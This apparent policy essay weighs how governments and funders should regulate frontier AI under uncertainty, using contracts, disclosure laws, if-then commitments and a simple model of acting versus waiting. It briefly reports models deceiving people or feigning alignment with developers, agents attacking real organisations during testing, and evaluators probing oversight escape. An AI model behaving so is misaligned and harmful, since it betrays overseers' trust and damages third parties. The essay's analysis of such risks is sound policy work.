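The Commission has partly solved its staffing problem by paying outsiders. In late 2025, it awarded contracts to METR, the evaluation company EquiStamp, and Epoch AI, according to The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’*. The three organisations are to help officials spot signs that a model could escape human oversight, partly by building tools for judging how the risk changes over time. The contracts give a regulator access to skills that would take it years to develop, and give evaluators an income that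 doesn't come from AI companies. But the evaluators are not all fully independent of those companies, since METR has also worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon. The tools will also need updating as models change, so the contracts would lose much of their value if they ended once the tools were finished.

Disclosure has already led to new research. Stelling and colleagues could compare companies' safety frameworks only because the companies had published them, as many had promised to do in Seoul. The Seoul agreement was voluntary and carried no penalties, but it still produced documents that outsiders could study and criticise.

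Incident reports may be more valuable, since evaluators have little other evidence about what happens outside tests. From 2027, California must publish an anonymised summary each year of the reports it receives. The UK's new unit for rogue agents could add detailed investigations, like those aviation authorities use to learn from each accident. Lawsuits can also reveal incidents, as California's case against OpenAI did, although a plaintiff's account is not neutral.

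The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a new bipartisan group of more than two dozen House members, also plans to examine incidents. When an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, the caucus plans to use its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out why. This could produce a quick first account, but the members have no special power to demand records and will depend on what those contacts choose to tell them.

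Governments can also keep knowledge from the public. HeadTopics reports that former officials say CAISI's staff have recently had to report informally to a White House office, and that critics fear political interference with its findings. Even without interference, other evaluators can't build on assessments that the centre doesn't publish.

### How long voluntary promises last

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which included one of the best-known voluntary promises in the field, a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate for the next level of capability. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company dropped the pledge in February 2026 and that, under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

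This is only one case, so we can't infer from it how long such promises usually last. But the reason for the change probably applies to other companies. A company gives up little by promising to pause while dangerous capabilities are far away, but it gives up much more once they are close and rivals are at the same stage, so it is most likely to drop the promise shortly before it would matter.

Voluntary restraint continued after the pledge ended. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused in the summer of 2026, but only after something had gone wrong. The pledge was meant to make a company stop before any harm occurred, even if stopping let a rival get ahead.

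Anthropic's new policy also relies more on safety roadmaps and published risk reports. The company has given up part of its promise to act but still promises to publish information. This could even be an improvement for outsiders who study AI risks, but the reports are a poor substitute if they were counting on Anthropic to stop.

California's law wouldn't prevent another company from making the same change. A developer may revise its framework, but it has to publish any material change within 30 days and justify it. This makes it harder to abandon a promise quietly and gives critics and investors a chance to object.

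Laws can also be weakened before they take effect. New York brought its RAISE Act closer to California's less demanding law before the act came into force. Congress could still override both laws, depending on which version of a federal bill it passes. But legislators have to vote publicly to change a law, while Anthropic could change its own policy without asking anyone outside the company.

### What nobody can compare yet

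Researchers haven't evaluated most of these measures, and several will be difficult to evaluate even with more data. Developers generally sell the same models in every US state, so people in Texas may benefit from California's law almost as much as Californians do. Researchers therefore can't measure the law's effect by comparing states with and without it, as they might for a speed limit. Comparing the years before and after the law is also difficult, because companies tightened their controls in 2026 in response to the Hugging Face break-in and might have done so without any law.

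Reported incidents can rise even when a law is working as intended. Suppose companies have 40 serious incidents a year and disclose 10% of them, so the public hears of four. A new law then halves incidents to 20 and raises the share disclosed to 60%, so the public hears of 12. To interpret the reports, researchers need an independent estimate of how many incidents companies fail to disclose, perhaps from audits of their internal records.

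Research grants are easier to follow, but it's not obvious what to count as success. One option is to measure a benchmark's cost per month of useful life. A $1 million benchmark that saturates after 10 months costs $100,000 a month, while a $2 million benchmark that lasts 30 months costs about $67,000 a month. By this measure, Zero Energy was a failure because a model solved it on first use, yet its results strongly supported OpenAI's Critical rating. A better record would show which decisions each test informed and what the decision-makers would have done without it. Funders could easily ask for this in future grants.

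The available estimates of value for money are too general to show what AISI's work is worth. DSIT estimates that each pound of public research spending in the UK eventually generates £8 in net benefits. That figure is an average across all public research, from medicine to space, most of which aims to create something useful. AISI's work aims to prevent harm, so its largest benefit might be an attack that never happens, which no one could count.

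Better evidence on the laws will arrive from 2027, when California publishes its first summary of incidents and New York starts receiving reports. The Illinois audits will follow in 2028, by which time the models that prompted these laws will be several generations old.

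## Whether to fund research first or act first

Governments may not be able to wait until 2028 for better evidence. Early rules may be useless or harmful, but waiting may leave governments without rules when AI causes harm. The international reports led by Yoshua Bengio call this the "evidence dilemma".

Governments have sometimes acted too soon and sometimes waited too long. The US once restricted exports of encryption software and proposed guaranteeing the authorities access to private messages, because criminals could use encryption to hide. Courts and the executive branch later rolled these restrictions back, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan describe this case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* The government waited too long on tobacco.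 In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". Each group chose an example that suits its argument, so we can't infer from these two cases which mistake is more common.

### How much evidence to demand

In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that governments should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that are hard to reverse. One reason is that a rule is useful only if AI increases an existing danger.

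Governments that take this position can still act, because policy can also produce evidence. Its supporters want governments to encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more, track harm after release, and protect outside researchers. Researchers need the protection because testing safeguards involves trying to get past them, which many companies' terms of use forbid.

Casper and colleagues agree that policy should produce evidence, but they think requiring a high standard of proof before acting can prevent this. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. Some harms are harder to study than others, and a record without disasters can be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. Nine successes in a row are compatible with a chance of disaster as high as 28% on each launch, by the calculation used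 earlier for repeated failures.

Casper and colleagues propose treating two kinds of regulation differently. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, for example by banning the release of certain models. Process regulation governs how they do it, for example by requiring them to register a model or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since these would supply the missing evidence.

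They list 15 process measures, including risk assessments, outside audits, whistleblower protection and reports on how people use a model after release. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of these, while the US and the UK had adopted one each. California and New York have since passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reports.

Requiring companies to document risks also changes what they learn about those risks. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that if an engineer describes a possible flaw in an email, an opposing lawyer could use it in court. A company that follows such advice keeps fewer records of its own risks. If every developer had to keep these records, not writing risks down would no longer be the safer choice.

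Critics could object that process rules are a first step towards stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work. This is a good reply for reporting rules, which are cheap and don't stop anyone from releasing a model, but it is weaker for compulsory audits. If a company needs an audit before release and there are too few auditors, the rule can hold up a product as effectively as a ban.

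The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest. They mostly agree about disclosure and testing, but not about how much proof a government needs before it restricts a model.

### Preparing society instead of restricting models

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that experts will ever agree on how dangerous AI is. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they recommend policies that help, or at least do no harm, whoever turns out to be right. They want governments to reduce uncertainty by funding research on risks and monitoring how people use AI. But they mainly recommend building resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

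Measures against biological weapons include screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. For cyberattacks, they include helping schools, hospitals and power companies find their own security flaws. These measures would also work against attackers who don't use AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that what they call extraordinary interventions need stronger justification. A policy is more extraordinary if it responds to a harm that hasn't happened yet, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal democratic process. They also doubt that restrictions on models would last. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no similar physical bottleneck, and openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones.

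AISI's cyber results support Kapoor and Narayanan on that last point. But a few months can be valuable if defenders use them, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. They also admit that governments have underinvested in resilience, which requires many agencies and organisations to work together. That could easily take longer than the models take to catch up, so governments should start building resilience early and still use short-term restrictions.

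Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about AI systems that act against their users' wishes has held up less well. They expected such systems to fail in less important settings before anyone trusted them with serious decisions. In 2026, agents did fail early, but some of those failures were attacks on real organisations during testing.

### Steps that governments are unlikely to regret

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" the automation of AI research. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) responded in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They aren't sure that slowing AI down would do more good than harm, but they think the government should be ready to do it.

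Their summary, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, sets five conditions for a measure:

- It affects only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It barely slows the spread of existing AI, and ideally speeds it up.
- It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if the danger never appears.
- It doesn't put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
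- It doesn't create an authority that someone could easily misuse.

Fist and colleagues want companies to publish more about what drives AI progress, but they would leave this voluntary. They would legally require companies to disclose information about risk management, serious incidents and the principles that they train their models to follow. They also argue for acting early, because if AI causes a shock and the government has no plan, public anger could lead to badly designed measures, such as broad bans on data centres.

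Winter and Bullock make a similar case in *Radical Optionality*, based on lead times. A government that wants to regulate AI well needs expert staff, secure ways to receive information, and rules it can update quickly. It can't create these in the month after a disaster. They propose that governments prepare to regulate without regulating much yet, so taxpayers would bear most of the cost instead of AI companies.

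Preparation is the easiest of these positions to defend, but a measure that one person considers low-regret can look dangerous to another. For example, Fist and colleagues cover seven areas, including extending the US lead over China, which someone who sees competition between the two countries as the main danger might deeply regret. Preparation also postpones the hardest decision, which is when to use the new powers.

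### If-then commitments and what they need from measurement

A developer can try to make that decision in advance with an if-then commitment. The developer names a capability and the safeguards that must be in place if a model has it, and promises to delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready. Holden Karnofsky explains the idea in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Like Painter, he thinks people can agree on a commitment even if they disagree about how soon the capability will arrive.

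His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons, and involves a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The commitment takes effect if advice from a model would give this person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer must then make sure that determined users can't get such advice and that terrorists are very unlikely to steal the model.

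Nobody can test this directly. Besides harmless laboratory work like that in Active Site's trial, Karnofsky suggests having a human expert play a future AI model and advise novices by text message. This would show which steps need expert help, and the novices' questions could become a quick automated test. A cheaper option is to ask the model questions easier than the real task, since a model that fails them is unlikely to be a good adviser.

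Even Active Site's trial was too small to show that a model is below a 10% threshold. About 5% of the novices with AI completed the core tasks, but with so few people the true rate could be about 12%. A real attack has further steps, so the chance of completing one would be lower, but the trial can't show by how much.

An if-then commitment depends on several measurements, and all of them are difficult.

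| Part of the commitment | What someone has to find out | Main difficulty in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The capability | Whether the model has it | Tests can often rule it in but rarely rule it out |
| The safety margin | How long after the first warning the danger will arrive | Evaluators can misjudge it, as AISI did with Zero Energy |
| The safeguards | Whether they would stop a determined attacker | AISI's experts had broken every system they had tested by December 2025 |
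| The promise | Whether the developer did what it said | Few outside auditors have enough access |

Coefficient Giving warned in early 2025 that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role such commitments give them. Painter saw the same problem at METR, which spent months making research tasks that take people a full working day, then found that models might soon master them. He suggested that some commitments could rely on other triggers, such as how people use a model or how many incidents they report. These triggers are harder to game than a test, but they come later because someone must first misuse the model or have an accident.

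Barnett and Thiergart think evaluations can show the latest point at which a developer must act, but not that it is safe to wait until then. This is a useful way to think about if-then commitments.

Karnofsky acknowledges much of this. He describes the work as "experimenting and prototyping" and says nobody should assume it will be good enough if dangerous capabilities arrive within a few years. He also thinks the method is a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents. But he would not wait for the science to mature. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) recommends that companies manage risk the way they build products, by releasing an early version and improving it.

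A more basic objection is that people may not keep such promises. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a forum post, imagines a commitment someone could have written in 2020, to pause if AI systems appeared to deceive people or pretended to share their developers' aims. Models have since done this or come close, and companies didn't pause. The example relies on hindsight, because nobody had made that promise and it might have been a bad one, but it shows how people can get used to behaviour that once seemed alarming. This is a reason to write thresholds down early and have someone other than the developer enforce them. Karnofsky also expects voluntary commitments to fail in the long run unless regulation backs them.

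### When each kind of work is most useful

Funders have to decide not only whether to act before the evidence is complete, but also which work to do now and which to leave for later. The philosopher Toby Ord analysed this second question for risks that may be decades away in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014).

Ord's main reason to wait is what he calls nearsightedness. The further in the future a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. Someone could spend ten years on one approach to AI safety and then learn that it addressed the wrong problem, or that other researchers would have done the work anyway. A year of work done closer to the time of the danger would be better aimed.

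Some work is worth more when it comes early:

- **Changing direction.** If a field is working on the wrong problem, an early correction saves more wasted effort than a late one.
- **Improving skills and organisations.** A researcher who trains early can use the training for longer.
- **Growth.** People who join a field can recruit others, so Ord thinks an early hour of recruitment could lead to a hundred hours of later work.
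- **Work that has to happen in order.** Some research can't start until earlier research ends, and extra people can't do all the stages at once. Ord is least sure about this reason.

Ord thought that specific research done too early could plausibly have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while early work on growth or direction could have ten times as much, though these are rough judgements. He also allowed for some early research on specific dangers, because a field needs it to find out whether a risk is credible and to attract serious scientists.

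Ord's conclusion depended on the forecasts of the time. In a survey of 174 experts, the median respondent gave AI a 50% chance of reaching roughly human level by 2040, and the date was 2050 for a group of leading researchers. Ord therefore assumed that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. He recommended a decade of work on direction, skills and growth, followed by more research on specific dangers.

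That decade ended in 2024, so by Ord's reasoning the balance should now have shifted towards specific research, even for people who still believe the 2014 forecasts. For people who expect the danger sooner, growth has little time to compound. If nothing limits it, a field that grows by 20% a year will be 95 times as large after 25 years, but only 1.7 times as large after three.

Nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing what distant risks will look like, is also less of a problem now. Researchers can directly study models that might help a novice grow a virus or break into a company's network, which nobody could do in 2014. The next generation of models may still pose different problems.

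### A model of acting and waiting

A simple model with invented numbers shows when waiting for research is better than acting first. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a danger is real. If it is, it will do 100 units of harm over a certain period. A measure would halve the harm and would cost 4 units if it stayed in force for the whole period. Research would cost 0.5 units and would establish whether the danger is real after a fraction *s* of the period. Harm and costs build up evenly, and the government can introduce or repeal the measure at any time.

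The government could act throughout the period and do no research. The measure would prevent 50 units of harm if the danger is real, so the expected net gain, compared with doing nothing, is

act throughout = 0.1 × 50 − 4 = 1

It could do the research first and introduce the measure only if the danger turns out to be real. It would then gain 50 − 4 = 46 units in one case out of ten, but only for the part of the period that is left:

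research first = 0.1 × 46 × (1 − s) − 0.5 = 4.1 − 4.6s

Or it could introduce the measure at once, do the research at the same time, and repeal the measure if there is no danger. This adds the benefit of acting during the research, which is 1 × *s*:

act while researching = 4.1 − 4.6s + s = 4.1 − 3.6s

| Share of the period that research takes | Act throughout | Research first | Act while researching |
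|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 1 | about 0 | 0.9 |

Researching first is better than acting throughout only if *s* is below 3.1 / 4.6, or about 0.67. Research is valuable here because it has a 90% chance of saving the government from paying for an unnecessary measure. But if the research takes more than two-thirds of the period, too much of the harm will already have happened.

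With these numbers, acting while researching is always better than researching first, because the measure is worth having even at the original odds. It is also better than acting throughout, unless the research takes more than about 86% of the period.

### When the answer changes

The next table shows how the results change if the research takes half the period.

| Assumption | Act throughout | Research first | Act while researching |
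|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 1 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| The measure costs 6 instead of 4 | −1 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| The government can't repeal the measure | 1 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| The research has a 50% chance of finding nothing useful | 1 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

If the measure costs 6 units, that is more than the 5 units of harm it is expected to prevent. The government should then wait for the research unless it would take more than about 89% of the period, in which case it should do nothing. A small change in the cost therefore reverses the advice.

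If the government can't repeal the measure, research has no value once the measure is in force, and its cost is wasted. The choice is then between acting for the whole period and doing the research first, and researching first is better as long as *s* is below 0.67. A legislature can repeal most laws but may not get round to it. If the research takes half the period, acting in the meantime is better than waiting only if repeal is at least 72% likely. If it takes a quarter, repeal has to be at least 91% likely, because an unnecessary law that isn't repealed would remain in force for longer after the research ends.

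An expiry date makes a law much more likely to end, because it lapses unless legislators renew it. But they might also fail to renew a law that has turned out to be necessary. Recent experience suggests that AI rules are not especially hard to weaken. New York softened its RAISE Act before it took effect, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

Waiting is less attractive if the research may fail. The table assumes that the government introduces the measure anyway when the research fails. If the government keeps waiting for proof instead, the gain from doing research first drops from 0.9 to 0.65. Casper and colleagues fear this kind of delay. Research can also give a false all-clear, which is worse than no answer because the government might repeal a measure it needs.

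The model also supports two of the positions described above, process regulation and preparation. Suppose a reporting rule, which is a form of process regulation, costs 0.1 and gives researchers data that let them finish after 40% of the period instead of 50%. Finishing earlier would be worth 0.46 under research first and 0.36 under acting while researching, so the rule's benefit would be several times its cost even if it prevented no harm directly. Now suppose a government needs a quarter of the period to hire staff and write rules. If it starts only when the research ends, it loses a quarter of the 4.6 units it could have gained, or 1.15. It could avoid this loss by preparing during the research.

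Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations of this kind. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, but AI catastrophes have no such record, and forecasters' estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more. This is a serious objection because the best choice in the model depends on the chance of danger. If a measure costs 4 units, acting before the research is worthwhile only if that chance is above 8%. At 1%, even the research isn't worth its cost. At 30%, acting throughout gains 11 units, and research first does better only if it takes less than about 17% of the period.

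So a government can't use the model to decide what to do about a real danger. The model is more useful for finding out what people disagree about. Two officials may both want to wait, one because they think the danger is unlikely and the other because they think the research will be quick. If the research runs late, only the second should change their mind.

### Short and long forecasts

The share *s* depends on how long the research takes and how soon the danger could arrive. Suppose a research programme takes two years. If most of the harm could happen within the next two and a half years, *s* is 0.8, and if it could happen over 20 years, *s* is 0.1. Both cases assume the same total harm and costs.

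| Forecast | *s* | Act throughout | Research first | Act while researching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two and a half years | 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 20 years | 0.1 | 1 | 3.6 | 3.7 |

With the short forecast, researching first is the worst of the three choices, and acting at once is better even if the government can never repeal the measure. People who expect fast progress are therefore right to worry about delay. With the long forecast, acting during the research adds only 0.1, and this gain disappears unless repeal is at least 97% certain, so people who expect slow progress are right to worry about rules that outlive their purpose.

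The model also assumes that harm builds up evenly over time. If a danger is real but can't do harm until later, waiting does less harm. If-then commitments are meant for this case, because they defer the cost of safeguards until an AI model is close to needing them, provided the warning comes early enough.

Recent evidence favours planning for fast progress, at least in some areas. Fist and colleagues report that AI capabilities in cybersecurity are doubling about every five months. In 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that even the early steps governments were taking might be "at least a year out of step" with AI. His company has long argued for some of these policies, but the delays described earlier support his claim. The international network of AI safety institutes took 20 months to produce its first guidance. At the rate Fist and colleagues report, AI capabilities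 in cybersecurity would double four times in that period.

The best choice also depends on the danger. For cyberattacks, much of the evidence a government might have waited for already exists, since in tests two models took over a hardened network without help. More research on whether AI can do this would change few decisions, so the urgent questions are which safeguards work and how to help defenders. For biological weapons, it is still unclear how much current models help novices. A new trial would take about eight months, soon enough to be useful under most forecasts. Meanwhile, developers can keep their existing safeguards and relax them if the trial shows that the models help novices little.

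### Who pays

The model adds up everyone's gains and losses, but in practice different people pay for research, pay for safeguards and suffer the harm. This affects what each of them will prefer.

An AI company pays for most safeguards but would suffer only part of a catastrophe. If it paid the full 4 units for the measure and would bear a tenth of the harm, acting throughout would gain it 0.5 and cost it 4, so it would prefer to wait however long the research took. A company's call for more evidence may still be right, but a government should check the reasoning independently. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 17 researchers who called for evidence-based policy in a 2024 article had industry ties that the article didn't disclose. The article later included a general note that some authors had other affiliations.

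Governments are the only funders that can choose all three options in the model, which are to pay for research, pass a measure and repeal it. They can also speed up research by requiring companies to provide access and data. But a government that restricts people has to justify the restriction to citizens who disagree about the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this burden a drawback in itself, and the model doesn't include it. This burden matters much less for research grants and for hiring experts, so governments can do both on weaker evidence than they would need for a ban.

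A philanthropist can't pass a law, so the choice is between funding research and trying to persuade a government to act. Suppose a campaign costs 0.5, as much as the research, and raises the chance that the government introduces the measure by 20 percentage points. With a 10% chance of danger, acting throughout is worth only 1, so the campaign is worth 0.2, less than it costs. With a 30% chance, the campaign is worth 2.2. A philanthropist who is fairly sure of the danger should therefore be more willing to pay for campaigns, while one who is unsure will usually do better to pay for research.

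Research helps only if somebody acts on the result. If it takes half the period, it is worth 2.3 before subtracting its cost when the government is certain to respond, and half that when there is an even chance of a response. Philanthropists can improve those odds by choosing questions whose answers a government or company has already promised to act on, which is another reason to want good if-then commitments. They can also pay to train evaluators, whose skills will be useful whichever danger turns out to be real.
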